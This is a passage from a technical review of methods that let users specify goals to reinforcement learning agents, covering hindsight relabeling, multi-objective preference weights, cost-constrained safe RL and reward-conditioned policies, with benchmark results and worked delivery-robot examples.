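A real robot arm that started with no successes reached a 56% success rate after 160 attempts with relabeling, compared with 22% without it. In simulation, relabeling matched the ordinary method's best performance with about a fifth as many attempts.

The strongest evidence that the labels themselves were responsible for the success comes from a task in which a simulated robot has to close a microwave. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the new instructions among groups of attempts but left the movements and rewards unchanged, success fell from 94% to 0%. Rewording the original instruction or assigning random rewards brought little benefit.

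Imitating the relabeled attempts worked badly in one set of simulated tasks. The imitation method reached 1.5% success after 20 training steps, compared with 22.8% for ordinary GRPO and 29.1% for GRPO with relabeling. It also used a different training loss, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of imitation, but it suggests that good labels may not be enough for a model that learns only by copying.

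Engineers have also begun to relabel the runs of language agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps. *AgentHER* (2026) accepts a new goal for a failed run only if the logged observations support every factual claim in the goal and two language-model judges both give high confidence that the run achieved it. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) describes a system that writes lessons from past runs into a knowledge base. The system draws notes on what went wrong from a run that failed its original task, and notes on what to do from the same run relabeled with a task it passes. Relabeling raised the share of passing runs from half to about two thirds.

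*RELACE* (2026) uses the outcome to judge individual actions. It puts the final observation into the agent's prompt as if it had been the target, and measures how much this changes the probability of the action the agent took. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* makes a similar comparison.

*Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) relabels a language model's incorrect arithmetic derivations as correct solutions to modified problems. This makes sense if the model misread 12 + 9 as 12 + 7 and answered 19. But if it wrote that 7 × 8 is 54, no change to the question makes that step correct, and training on the new label would teach the model the mistake.

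### Learning about every goal at once

Choosing a good new label matters less if the learner can use all of them. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, trained an agent on 512 goals in Craftax, a survival game with goals from collecting wood to reaching the deepest dungeon. Copying each episode 512 times, once for each goal, would be very slow. Their network, LEO, takes only the state as input and outputs a value for every action under every goal, so it can learn about all the goals in a single pass. This was 34% slower than training on one goal at a time, but 264 times faster than making the copies.

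LEO made progress on many hard goals that other methods rarely reached, but it often did worse on easy ones. An ordinary network that receives the goal as an input can devote all its capacity to that goal, while LEO has to divide its capacity among 512 goals. Matthews and colleagues therefore trained the two together. The ordinary network never learned to collect coal when trained alone. In joint training, LEO learned a rough method early, which produced enough successes for the ordinary network to learn a good one. On a simpler version of the game with 136 goals, hindsight experience replay did better than LEO by itself.

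### What the log and the designer have to supply

A program can label an episode with a new reward only if it can compute that reward from the log. Matthews and colleagues chose goals that a program can check from the agent's observations. If a robot's log has no sound recording or other measure of noise, nobody can label its quiet trips afterward. A vision-language model can fill some gaps from video, but its labels are judgments and may be wrong. Xu and colleagues found that learning slowed when they removed the option to answer "Nothing" or the option to be unsure.

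The data also has to contain the behaviour, although a network can generalise to some extent, and hindsight experience replay can learn to reach a goal that no training episode reached. Xu and colleagues note that repetitive or uninformative attempts leave few useful goals to recover. Relabeling the delivery robot's log could let a user ask for trips without bumps, but it could not supply an example of four parcels delivered without a bump, because no such trip took place.

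The designer still has to decide before training what the labels will measure. For LEO, the designer chooses a finite list of goals, and for the Categorical Decision Transformer, a feature and a set of bins. Even the Bi-directional version can summarise only the states the designer chose to record.

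## Weighting several reward components at runtime

A designer can let the user choose part of the goal by recording each reward component separately and making the components' relative weights an input to the model.

### The weighted sum and the Pareto front

In such a system the reward at each step is a vector, a list with one number for each reward component, such as speed and energy saved. Adding up each component over the episode gives a vector return $(R_1, \dots, R_n)$. The user supplies preference weights $\omega_1, \dots, \omega_n$, which usually add up to 1, and the weighted sum turns the vector into a single score:

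$$\omega_1 R_1 + \omega_2 R_2 + \dots + \omega_n R_n$$

With two components, only the ratio of the weights affects which episode scores highest, so the delivery robot's score can be parcels minus $w$ times bumps, where the user chooses $w$. Setting $w = 0$ gives the robot's earlier reward A, and $w = 2$ gives reward B.

| Episode | Parcels | Bumps | Score | $w=0$ | $w=0.5$ | $w=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
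| 1 | 4 | 2 | $4-2w$ | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | $3-w$ | 3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Episode 1 is best when $w$ is below 0.5, and episode 3 is best when it is above. Episode 2 is never the best, because episode 3 delivered as many parcels with fewer bumps. Episode 3 therefore dominates episode 2, meaning it is at least as good on every component and better on at least one. Episodes 1 and 3 are the only ones in the log that no other episode dominates, so they form the log's Pareto front. Moving along the front improves one component and worsens another.

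The weights let the user choose between these two trips, but only in terms of parcels and bumps. Suppose the robot made two other trips, each with three parcels and no bumps, and blocked a fire exit on one of them. Both trips have the same score for every $w$, so no setting can express a preference for the trip that kept the exit clear.

### Episodes recorded with known weights

*Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making via Offline Multi-Objective RL* (Zhu, Dang and Grover, 2023) extended return-conditioned models to vector rewards. Its data set, D4MORL, has 1.8 million episodes from six simulated robot tasks. Five tasks have two reward components, such as speed and energy saving for HalfCheetah, or running and jumping for Hopper. The sixth is a version of Hopper with energy saving as a third component.

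The episodes come from collections of trained policies, about 70 for the four-legged Ant and 2,445 for three-component Hopper. For each episode, a program draws random weights, finds the policy that fits them best, and records what it does along with the weights. In the "expert" half of the data, the policy acts normally. In the "amateur" half, the program disturbs the policy's actions, on about two thirds of the steps in most tasks.

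Unlike a return label, which records what the episode earned, a weight label therefore describes the policy that produced the episode. Most real logs would not contain weight labels.

The way the program matches policies to weights also affects what the labels mean. Zhu and colleagues estimate a policy's weights from its shares of the total return, so a policy that earns 3,000 for speed and 1,000 for energy saving counts as 75% speed. Suppose another policy earns 2,600 and 2,500. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the second policy has the higher weighted sum, 2,575 against 2,500, but the program would pick the first because its shares match the weights. The labels are therefore closer to a desired mix of rewards than to the relative value of each reward.

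This probably explains why D4MORL has no Hopper episodes with a weight of 100% on running, an exclusion that *[Re] FairDICE* (2026), a replication study that uses the same data, also mentions. The reason given is that the robot cannot run without jumping. That makes 100% running impossible as a mix of rewards, but it still makes sense as an exchange rate, under which the robot should run as well as it can and jump only as far as that helps.

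### How Pareto-Efficient Decision Agents work

Zhu and colleagues call their models Pareto-Efficient Decision Agents, or PEDA. The transformer version works as follows:

1. A program adds up each reward component over the rest of the episode, which gives a vector return-to-go.
2. It rescales each component so that the lowest return in the data becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then multiplies each by its weight.
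3. It attaches the weights to every state, action and return-to-go before they enter the network.
4. The network learns to predict the recorded actions, as in an ordinary decision transformer.
5. At runtime the user enters weights, and a formula fitted to the data converts them into a starting target for each component.

Zhu and colleagues arrived at the third step after first giving the weights their own item in the sequence, which tended to have little effect on the model's output. The original decision transformer had a similar weakness with returns-to-go on some robots. Of the four arrangements Zhu and colleagues tried, attaching the raw weights to every other item worked best. They also built an RvS version, which takes only the current step as input.

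### Hypervolume, with and without weights

Researchers usually score these models by hypervolume, the size of the region of outcomes that a model's results dominate, measured from a poor reference point. If the reference point for the delivery robot is no parcels and three bumps, episode 3 is better by three parcels and three bumps, so it covers a rectangle of area 9. Episode 1 is better than the reference by four parcels and one bump, so it covers a rectangle of area 4, but 3 of that lies inside the first rectangle. Episode 2 adds no area, so the total is 10.

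Zhu and colleagues ran each model at 501 evenly spaced weight settings, or 325 for three-component Hopper. Some of their results are below. The units differ between tasks, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Task and data | Recording policies | Transformer with weights | Transformer without weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-component Hopper, expert | 3.73 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| Walker, expert | 5.21 | 4.89 | 0.65 |
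| HalfCheetah, expert | 5.79 | 5.73 | 5.59 |
| Three-component Hopper, amateur | 3.09 | 1.04 | 1.64 |
| Walker, amateur | 4.99 | 3.10 | 3.76 |

The weights helped on all six expert data sets, but on amateur data the transformer did worse with them on two of the six tasks. The weights themselves probably did not cause the worse result on Hopper, because the RvS version scored 2.77 with them and 1.30 without them.

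On HalfCheetah the transformer did well even without weights as an input, apparently because its return targets already contained a good deal of information about the trade-off. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the vector of returns with a single weighted return, the score without weights fell from 5.59 to 4.43. With weights, the same change made little difference (5.73 and 5.70).

Hypervolume does not measure which weights led to which outcome. A model that ran fast when the user asked for economy, and saved energy when the user asked for speed, would still get the highest score as long as its outcomes covered the front.

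### When weights and return targets contradict each other

The weights and the target return given to a PEDA model both bear on the trade-off between components, and they can conflict. An ordinary decision transformer often does well with a target near the best return in the data. With several components, the best recorded values may not occur together. For the delivery robot, they are four parcels and no bumps, which no trip achieved. A target of four parcels and two bumps fits weights that favour parcels, while three parcels and no bumps fits weights that favour care.

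Setting the targets therefore requires knowing which returns go with which weights. Zhu and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts each component's return from the weights. With two components, its predictions lie on a straight line, but a Pareto front is usually curved, so some targets will be a little too easy or too hard. The researchers fitted the regression only to expert data, because poor episodes would have made the targets too low, so the amateur results above relied partly on better data. They suggest that using only the best episodes for each set of weights would work about as well.

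Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MODULI*, measured how much the mismatch matters. Their model is a diffusion planner. It starts from random noise, refines it into a sequence of future states that suits the requested weights and returns, and uses a second network to work out the actions. In one version, they rescaled returns by the range of the whole data set and asked for the maximum on every component. In another, they rescaled each episode's returns by the range among episodes with similar weights:

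$$\frac{g - g_{\min}(\text{similar weights})}{g_{\max}(\text{similar weights}) - g_{\min}(\text{similar weights})}$$

A target of 1 then means the highest return achieved with similar weights, which is much more likely to be possible. On expert data, defining the target this way raised the hypervolume from 1.48 to 2.07 for Hopper and from 2.70 to 5.20 for Walker. However, a target no longer stands for a fixed amount of reward. A speed target of 1 means a fast run when speed has a high weight and a slower run when energy saving does.

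### Normalisation as an exchange rate

Rescaling has a less obvious effect on what the weights mean. Suppose an engineer rescales the delivery robot's components to run from 0 to 1 and lets the user weight the results. The log has between 0 and 4 parcels and between 0 and 2 bumps, so one parcel is worth a quarter of the parcel scale and one bump half of the bump scale. With equal weights, a bump costs as much as two parcels. In general,

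$$w = \frac{\omega_{\text{bumps}}}{\omega_{\text{parcels}}} \times \frac{\text{range of parcels}}{\text{range of bumps}}$$

If the log gains one disastrous trip, with no parcels and ten bumps, the range of bumps grows from 2 to 10, and $w$ falls from 2 to 0.4 under the same equal weights. Episode 1 now scores 3.2 and episode 3 still scores 3, so the trip with more bumps becomes the best one. The single bad trip changed the ranking by reducing the penalty for each bump, even though nobody's preference about bumps had changed.

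PEDA is less exposed to this than a system that picks episodes by their normalised score, because its weight labels come from the raw returns of the recording policies. A wider range would change the network's inputs but not each episode's weight labels.

Even the raw components depend on hand-chosen constants that set how much each quantity is worth relative to the others. In D4MORL's two-component Hopper task, the running reward multiplies forward speed by 1.5, while the jumping reward multiplies a measure of height by 12. HalfCheetah's speed reward stops rising at a speed of 4, so even a user who puts all the weight on speed cannot ask for more than that.

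### Preferences missing from the data

Real logs will rarely cover every set of weights. Yuan and colleagues made two kinds of incomplete data from D4MORL, one with gaps in the range of weights and one with both ends cut off. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, repeated these tests in November 2026 with 30% of the data removed. Their own model, FP2, also builds its plans from noise. It trains first on all the remaining episodes and then on the ones closest to the Pareto front. These are the hypervolumes for HalfCheetah with expert data:

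| Model | Gaps in the weights | Ends missing |
|---|---|---|
| PEDA, transformer | 5.69 | 5.04 |
| PEDA, RvS | 5.73 | 5.46 |
| MODULI | 5.78 | 5.74 |
| FP2 | 5.79 | 5.79 |

The PEDA transformer scored 5.73 with complete data, so by comparison it performed well when the data had gaps but badly when the ends of the range were missing. This fits the earlier results on return targets, where models interpolated much better than they extrapolated.

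According to Yuan and colleagues, a diffusion planner given unfamiliar weights tends to use the nearest familiar ones instead. To avoid this, MODULI trains an extra network on how plans change as the weights shift. If the data stop at an 80% weight on speed and the user asks for 90%, MODULI starts from the plan for 80% and moves it further in the learned direction. This extends the front somewhat, though not always accurately. On Hopper, with the ends of the weight range missing from the training data, MODULI's results in the unfamiliar region were further from the predicted best returns than the results of PEDA's RvS version were.

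Yang and colleagues also checked whether the outcomes suited the weights, which hypervolume does not measure. Their alignment score compares the directions of the model's outcome and a reference outcome on the front. A score of 1 means the same direction and 0.5 means a right angle. On weights it had never seen, FP2 scored at least 0.97 on four of the six tasks, 0.85 on Ant and 0.54 on Hopper. Another 1,000 training steps on the missing episodes raised the Hopper score only to 0.60.

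Hypervolume and alignment with the user's weights can move in opposite directions. On the Hopper data with gaps, FP2's second stage of training raised hypervolume from 2.01 to 2.08, which means the model covered the front slightly better, but its alignment score fell from 0.92 to 0.56, so it matched the user's weights much less closely. FP2's hypervolume gains over MODULI were also small, with a median of about 1% across 36 comparisons.

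FP2 also accepts phrases such as "run economically". Fixed templates generate these phrases from the numerical weights, so users can express a trade-off in words, but the phrases don't add any reward components.

### Preferences that a weighted sum cannot express

Some reasonable preferences between recorded components do not correspond to any set of weights. If the robot's original log also had a sixth trip with six parcels and five bumps, episode 1 would be a compromise between the careful episode 3 and the reckless new trip, and no episode would dominate it. But a user who wanted that compromise would get one of the two extremes instead, because no $w$ gives episode 1 the highest score. Its score, $4-2w$, is below the new trip's $6-5w$ when $w$ is less than 2/3, and below episode 3's score of 3 when $w$ is more than 1/2.

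A different scoring rule can select it. Yao, Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *In-Context Preference-Conditioned Pareto Set Learning from Limited Offline Data*, use the Tchebycheff score for design problems such as engineering. It looks only at the component with the worst weighted shortfall from an ideal:

$$\max_j \; \omega_j \times (\text{shortfall on component } j)$$

The best option is the one with the lowest score. If the ideal is six parcels and no bumps, and both weights are 0.5, Episode 3 scores 1.5 because it is three parcels short. The reckless trip scores 2.5 because it has five bumps. Episode 1 is two parcels short and has two bumps, so it scores 1 and is the best option. With a suitable ideal point, this rule can select any point on the Pareto front if the weights are chosen for that point.

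*AETDICE* (2026) notes that most offline methods for several objectives still rely on weighted sums, though FairDICE can handle certain non-linear criteria. Yuan and colleagues leave non-linear preferences as an open problem for MODULI. In a model with vector return targets, the user can also skip the weights and enter the target returns directly. A target of four parcels and two bumps selects episode 1 wherever it lies on the front. However, the user then has to know which combinations of returns are possible, and weights were meant to remove that need.

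### A cost limit as a second target

Perhaps the most common non-linear preference is a limit, such as "deliver as much as possible with at most two bumps". This also selects episode 1. Research on safe reinforcement learning treats the harmful component as a cost and states the problem as

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le \kappa$$

where $R$ is the return, $C$ is the total cost and $\kappa$ is the limit. The limit applies to the average, so a robot that alternates between no bumps and four bumps satisfies a limit of two.

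*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives the model a cost-to-go as well as a return-to-go. The user sets both targets, and after each step the program subtracts the reward from the return target and the cost from the cost target. A single trained model can therefore work under many cost limits.

The two targets can conflict in the same way as weights and returns. Given a target of four parcels and no bumps, the model might deliver four parcels and hit things, or avoid bumps and deliver fewer. Liu and colleagues wanted the cost target to win, so they added artificial examples to the training data:

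1. A program picks a cost limit at random from the range in the data.
2. It picks a return higher than any episode earned at that cost.
3. It finds the episode with the highest return among those within the limit.
4. It adds a copy of that episode, with the labels shifted so that they start at the impossible pair.

If the request were four parcels and no bumps, the program would choose episode 3 and label the copy "4 parcels, 0 bumps". Unlike a hindsight label, this label is false, because the trip delivered only three parcels. It works as an instruction for what to do when the request cannot be met.

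Liu and colleagues tested their model on five tasks in which simulated robots run or circle within boundaries. The table gives average results, with the cost limit scaled to 1 and the return scaled so that the best recorded episode scores 100:

| Model | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 82.99 | 0.72 |
| The same without the added examples | 84.97 | 1.54 |
| The same with a single predicted action | 86.02 | 4.55 |
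| Decision transformer with a cost input only | 86.37 | 4.42 |
| Imitation of safe episodes only | 71.04 | 0.39 |

Adding a cost input alone did not keep the robots within the user's limit. On one task, the average cost was nearly 12 times that limit. The added examples brought the average below the limit but lowered the return by about two points. Predicting a range of likely actions and sampling from it, as the full model does, also mattered. The version that predicted a single action (third row) far exceeded the limit on one task.

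With the cost target fixed, raising the return target eventually pushed the model without the added examples over the cost limit. The full model's return levelled off, and its cost stayed within the limit.

### Limits, aims and coverage

A cost label records an episode's exact cost, but a user who sets a limit means "this much or less". Suppose the user of the delivery robot asks for three parcels and at most one bump. Episode 2 is the one labeled with three parcels and one bump, so a model that follows the labels makes the robot hit something once, even though episode 3 delivered three parcels without hitting anything.

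Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, fix this by changing the cost labels. They discard every episode over the limit and shift the labels of the others so that they all start at $\kappa$:

$$\hat{C}'_t = \hat{C}_t + (\kappa - C)$$

With a limit of one bump, episodes 2 to 5 would all start with a cost label of 1, and the label would mean "within the limit". The method met the limit on 35 of 38 tasks. But the engineer has to set the limit before training, and the user can't choose a stricter or looser limit at runtime because every episode starts with the same cost label.

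Keeping that choice requires training episodes that achieved the requested combinations of outcomes. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee of Brandfonbrener and colleagues to pairs of targets, one for return and one for cost. The coverage term $\alpha$ becomes the share of episodes that had both the requested return and the requested cost. In the original delivery log, one trip in five delivered four parcels and three in five had no bumps, but no trip did both, so $\alpha$ for that pair is zero.

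The theorem's inequality for cost bounds how far the cost falls below the target, but safety depends on how far the cost rises above it. A similar argument should work in that direction, because these proofs bound how often an episode misses its target in either direction.

Bai and colleagues' own method, RCDT, keeps the two targets and changes the training. It gives more weight to episodes with high returns and low costs, and it adds one critic that favours actions with high predicted returns and another that penalises actions with high predicted costs. The cost penalty grows whenever the estimated cost is above a reference level. They compared RCDT with the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) on 34 tasks, averaging over three cost limits. CDT exceeded the limit on 11 tasks and RCDT on five. The largest gain was in simulated driving, where the average return rose from 0.40 to 0.69 and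 the cost fell from 0.95 to 0.71 of the limit. But on a task where a car has to circle inside a boundary, RCDT's cost was 2.14 times the limit, higher than CDT's 1.78.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also use the critics at runtime in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They keep the artificial examples of Liu and colleagues but no longer rely on the transformer alone to respect the cost target. Their method rules out actions that the cost critic predicts would break the limit, then picks the remaining action with the highest predicted return. They report higher returns and better compliance than earlier methods across 38 tasks. This filtering enforces the limit as long as the cost critic is accurate. Liu and colleagues found that older methods built on such estimates were often either far too cautious or far over the limit, because even a small error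 in the predicted cost can make the critic misjudge whether an action breaks the limit.

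## Models that take a reward function as input

Preference weights and cost limits only let a user rank outcomes by rewards that the designer has already fixed. A user who wants to specify the reward itself needs a model that takes a description of a scoring rule as input. Like a return target, this input gets its meaning from training. The designer has to score the same experience under many rules and give the model a description of the rule used each time. If the rule never changed during training, the network could fit the data without using the description.

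A user can describe a reward function by entering the parameters of a known formula, listing some states and their rewards, or giving a short demonstration.

### Entering the parameters of a formula

Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, use a reward with a fixed form and adjustable parameters:

$$r_\psi(s,a) = f(\psi, c_1(s,a), \dots, c_k(s,a))$$

Each $c$ is a reward component, and the parameters $\psi$ determine how the components combine. The function $f$ can be a weighted sum or a product with the parameters as exponents. For the delivery robot, the components would be parcels and bumps, and the parameters (1, −2) would give reward B.

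The designer picks one setting, $\psi^*$, as the nominal reward. Training then works like this:

1. The agent acts with $\psi^*$ as its input, so it gathers all its experience in pursuit of the nominal reward.
2. The program stores the separate components of each step's reward.
3. Whenever the program draws a stored step for training, it also picks parameters. Half the time it uses $\psi^*$, and otherwise it draws from a set of alternatives.
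4. It recomputes the step's reward with those parameters.
5. A critic learns to predict the return under those parameters, and a policy network learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. Both networks receive the parameters along with the state.

In single-task experiments, the alternatives multiply each nominal parameter by a random factor between 0.25 and 4. The factors are always positive, so the agent never trains on a version where a penalty becomes a bonus. In other experiments, the alternatives are the rewards for other tasks with the same robot. For example, a simulated dog has rewards for standing, walking, trotting and running that differ only in the target speed.

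Nauman and colleagues point out that changing the input to a decision transformer changes the target amount of one reward, whereas changing the input to their agent changes how the reward is computed. Their agent is also trained with an actor-critic method, which adjusts its actions towards the highest return the critic predicts instead of imitating episodes, so it optimises whichever reward the user enters. A user who wants a middling result has to find a parameter that expresses it, such as a target speed.

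### Moving away from the nominal reward

Nauman and colleagues tested the agent by changing only its reward input. They set target speeds from 0 to 12 for a simulated cheetah and various standing heights for a hopper, and they varied a humanoid's penalty for effort from one-sixteenth to 16 times its usual size. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an optimal policy scores 1, reward-conditioned training averaged 0.58 on the alternative rewards, compared with 0.26 for ordinary training.

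The agent needed no further training for these requests, but it had already trained on the alternative rewards using recomputed scores. The test therefore shows that an agent can learn to pursue rewards it did not pursue while gathering data, but not how it would respond to a reward outside the training set.

Performance fell as the requests moved away from the nominal reward. This is what one would expect if the stored experience contains fewer useful examples for distant requests. In a second comparison, the researchers included PCC, a method that gathers data under many preferences instead of one. The table gives scores over 500,000 steps of training, with the nominal reward first and the alternatives second:

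| Robot | Ordinary agent | Reward-conditioned agent | PCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 790 / 240 | 828 / 633 | 807 / 797 |
| Dog | 420 / 162 | 441 / 324 | 238 / 230 |
| Humanoid | 99 / 48 | 154 / 130 | 138 / 136 |

Wider exploration helped a lot with Walker's alternative rewards. On the harder dog tasks, PCC did worse than the reward-conditioned agent even on the alternative rewards, perhaps because it had to divide a small budget among many goals.

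The choice of alternative rewards also affected performance on the nominal reward. In a set of humanoid tasks, including a particular alternative changed nominal performance by −5% to +10%, and alternatives less similar to the nominal reward tended to help more. The extra rewards did not improve a small network's nominal performance, but they significantly improved that of a network with about eight times as many parameters.

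### Giving examples of states and their rewards

A user may want a reward that does not fit the designer's formula. Frans, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*, let the user describe it by example. Their method, FRE, starts from recorded episodes with no rewards attached:

1. A program draws a random reward function and uses it to score a sample of recorded states.
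2. An encoder network compresses these pairs of states and rewards into a short code, $z$.
3. A decoder network receives the code and some other states, and predicts their rewards.
4. Once the encoder has learned to produce useful codes, the researchers freeze it. They then train a policy that takes the code as input and maximises the random reward behind it.

The encoder and decoder train together to maximise

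$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \log q(\eta(s_k) \mid s_k, z)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(p(z \mid \text{pairs})\,\|\,u(z)\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the reward function and $q$ is the decoder's prediction. The second term penalises codes that carry more information than necessary, by measuring how far the encoder's output $p$ departs from a standard normal distribution $u$. At runtime the user scores 32 states, the encoder turns them into a code, and the policy uses the code to choose actions.

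The random reward functions come in equal shares from three families. Functions in the first give −1 at every step until the robot reaches a randomly chosen state. Those in the second are random weighted sums of the state variables, with many of the weights set to zero. Those in the third are small neural networks with random weights. Frans and colleagues call this choice "somewhat ad hoc". They could not use completely random functions, because a short code cannot summarise a function with no structure.

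### Turning a later reward into a policy

Forward-backward (FB) representations also accept a reward function after training, but they first learn which states each policy tends to reach. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) tested the method on a wide range of simulated robot tasks.

Suppose $M^\pi(s,a,s')$ is the expected number of future visits to state $s'$ if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$, with later visits counting for less. The value of the action under any reward $r$ is then

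$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M^\pi(s,a,s')\, r(s')$$

$M$ does not depend on the reward, so the model can learn it in advance. A complete table would be enormous, so FB approximates it with two networks that each output $d$ numbers:

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s')$$

$F$ summarises where the policy with code $z$ will go from here, $B$ summarises the ways of reaching $s'$, and $\rho(s')$ is how common $s'$ is in the data. Putting this into the formula for $Q$ gives

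$$Q(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z)^\top\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \rho}\left[B(s')\,r(s')\right]$$

The reward appears only in the average on the right, which FB uses as the code, $z_r$. Training has already made each policy $\pi_z$ pick the action with the largest $F(s,a,z)^\top z$, so the robot can act on the new reward immediately. If the user wants the robot to reach a particular state, the code is $B$ of that state.

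The designer does not specify any training rewards for FB, but the program trains the policies on randomly drawn codes. Each code corresponds to a reward built from the features in $B$, so there is still a training distribution over rewards. With a good data set, FB reached 85% of the score of a standard method that trained separately on each task's reward.

Frans and colleagues compared FRE with FB and with successor features, a related method where the designer chooses how to learn the state features. FRE received 32 scored states for each task and the other two received 5,120. The scores run from 0 to 100:

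| Tasks | FRE | FB | Successor features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a maze | 52.8 | 25.8 | 11.8 |
| Robot kitchen | 66 | 3 | 1 |
| Walker, velocity rewards | 34 | 64 | 38 |
| Cheetah, velocity rewards | 20 | 51 | 25 |

A third of FRE's training rewards were for reaching a state, which may explain its lead on the kitchen tasks, where a robot does things like open a microwave. The methods also used different reinforcement learning algorithms, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training rewards.

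### What a short code leaves out

Touati and colleagues note that with a code of $d$ numbers, the policies are exactly optimal only for a $d$-dimensional family of rewards. Any other reward still gets a code, so the user gets no warning that the model has replaced the requested reward with a different one.

Successor features make this easy to see, because they find the code by fitting the reward with a weighted sum of features. Suppose a robot's only feature is its speed, and a user scores four states. Two are at speed 1 without a bump, and two are at speed 2, one of them with a bump. The user gives the bump −1 and everything else 0. The least-squares weight is

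$$z = \frac{\sum \text{speed} \times \text{reward}}{\sum \text{speed}^2} = \frac{-2}{1+1+4+4} = -0.2$$

The model therefore treats the request as a penalty of 0.2 per unit of speed, and the best policy under that penalty is to stand still. A user who actually wanted this penalty would get the same code.

Ollivier (2025) points out in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* that every code of limited length has to group rewards like this. He proves that the best policy for a code is optimal for the average of all the rewards that share it, weighted by how likely the designer thinks each one is. If the designer assumes that the reward at each state is independent of the others, that average is exactly the fitted reward, here −0.2 times speed. Successor features therefore rest on an implicit assumption about which rewards users will want.

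Part of the error comes from the fitting method. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) still describes linear regression as the way to infer a code, but *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) argues that a code inferred this way can produce poor behaviour. Least squares minimises the error over all states, so it can badly misjudge the high-reward states that a good policy should seek out. The paper's alternative way of choosing a code improved performance on 18 of 20 tasks in one benchmark and 42 of 45 in another by selecting better policies from those the model had already learned.

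These methods also assume that someone can score a set of states in advance. Bagot (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, considers users who can only react to what the robot does. The robot has to try out policies to discover the reward, and balance exploration against using the best policy found so far.

### Showing a demonstration

*Prompting Decision Transformer for Few-Shot Policy Generalization* (Xu, Shen et al., 2022) introduced Prompt-DT, a decision transformer whose input begins with a prompt, a short piece of a demonstration containing states, actions and returns-to-go. During training, the prompt comes from the same task as the episode whose actions the network predicts, so the network can reduce its error by using the prompt to identify the task.

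The training tasks differ mainly in their goals. For the speed task, the researchers drew 40 target speeds between 0 and 3, trained on 35 and tested on the other five. For a four-legged robot, they trained on 45 directions of travel and tested on five. On these unseen goals, Prompt-DT did far better than the same model without a prompt, and two steps of demonstration were often enough.

The return target contributed little. When Xu and colleagues removed the returns-to-go from the main sequence but kept the prompt, performance was about the same on four of five groups of tasks. The exception was the group in which a robot arm had to reach numbers on a keypad.

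A demonstration also carries information about skill. When the researchers gave a model trained on expert data a prompt taken from random behaviour, its return dropped. If a user can only demonstrate a task badly, the model may therefore perform it badly.

Prompt-DT had some success with directions outside its training range. It beat the models without prompts on these directions, but its results varied widely. It failed to generalise on ML10, a more varied set of robot-arm tasks.

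In *A Minimalist Prompt for Zero-Shot Policy Learning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced the demonstration with the task's parameters, such as the goal speed. The decision transformer did as well as or better than the version with demonstrations. The researchers conclude that the model had been using the demonstration to estimate the parameters. Similar scores are only indirect evidence of that, but they suggest that a demonstration mostly helps the model identify the task within a family it was trained on. The training and test tasks came from the same distribution.

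Parameters can describe flexible requests. *Prompting Decision Transformers for Zero-Shot Reach-Avoid Policies* (Li and Zitnik, 2025) uses a prompt that lists a goal state and any number of regions to avoid. Each region is a box defined by a lower and an upper limit for every state variable. The training episodes come from random behaviour. A program labels each episode's last state as its goal, draws random boxes, and records whether the episode stayed out of them. It then copies the episode and redraws the boxes until the result is reversed, so the model trains on the same movements as both a success and a failure.

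The model could handle box sizes and numbers of boxes absent from its training data. In one such test, it improved on the best competing method's cost by 35.7%, even though the researchers had retrained that method for the new boxes. An input like this would let the delivery robot's user tell it to keep away from the fire exit, as long as its position is part of the recorded state.

### Whether a broad enough family removes the limit

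These limits might stop mattering if the designer trained on enough rewards. Touati and colleagues note that, practicality aside, a designer could list every possible reward to some precision and learn the best policy for each in advance. Some experimental evidence also supports training on a wider range of rewards. When Frans and colleagues trained FRE on each combination of its three reward families with the same training budget, the mixture of all three had the highest total score.

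However, Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, found that a very broad family can make learning harder. Many methods draw their training codes evenly from all directions in a $d$-dimensional space. If $m_\pi$ is the discounted total of each feature under policy $\pi$, that policy's return for code $z$ is $J(\pi,z) = m_\pi^\top z$. Averaged over random codes of length 1, the variance in return between policies is

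$$\mathbb{E}_z\left[\operatorname{Var}_\pi J(\pi,z)\right] = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i \lambda_i$$

The $\lambda_i$ measure how much the feature totals can vary in each direction. A robot's body limits what it can do, so the sum of the $\lambda_i$ need not grow as the designer adds dimensions. If the sum stays the same while $d$ goes from 50 to 1,000, the variance falls by a factor of 20. Good and bad policies then earn almost the same return on most training rewards, which gives the learner little information for telling them apart.

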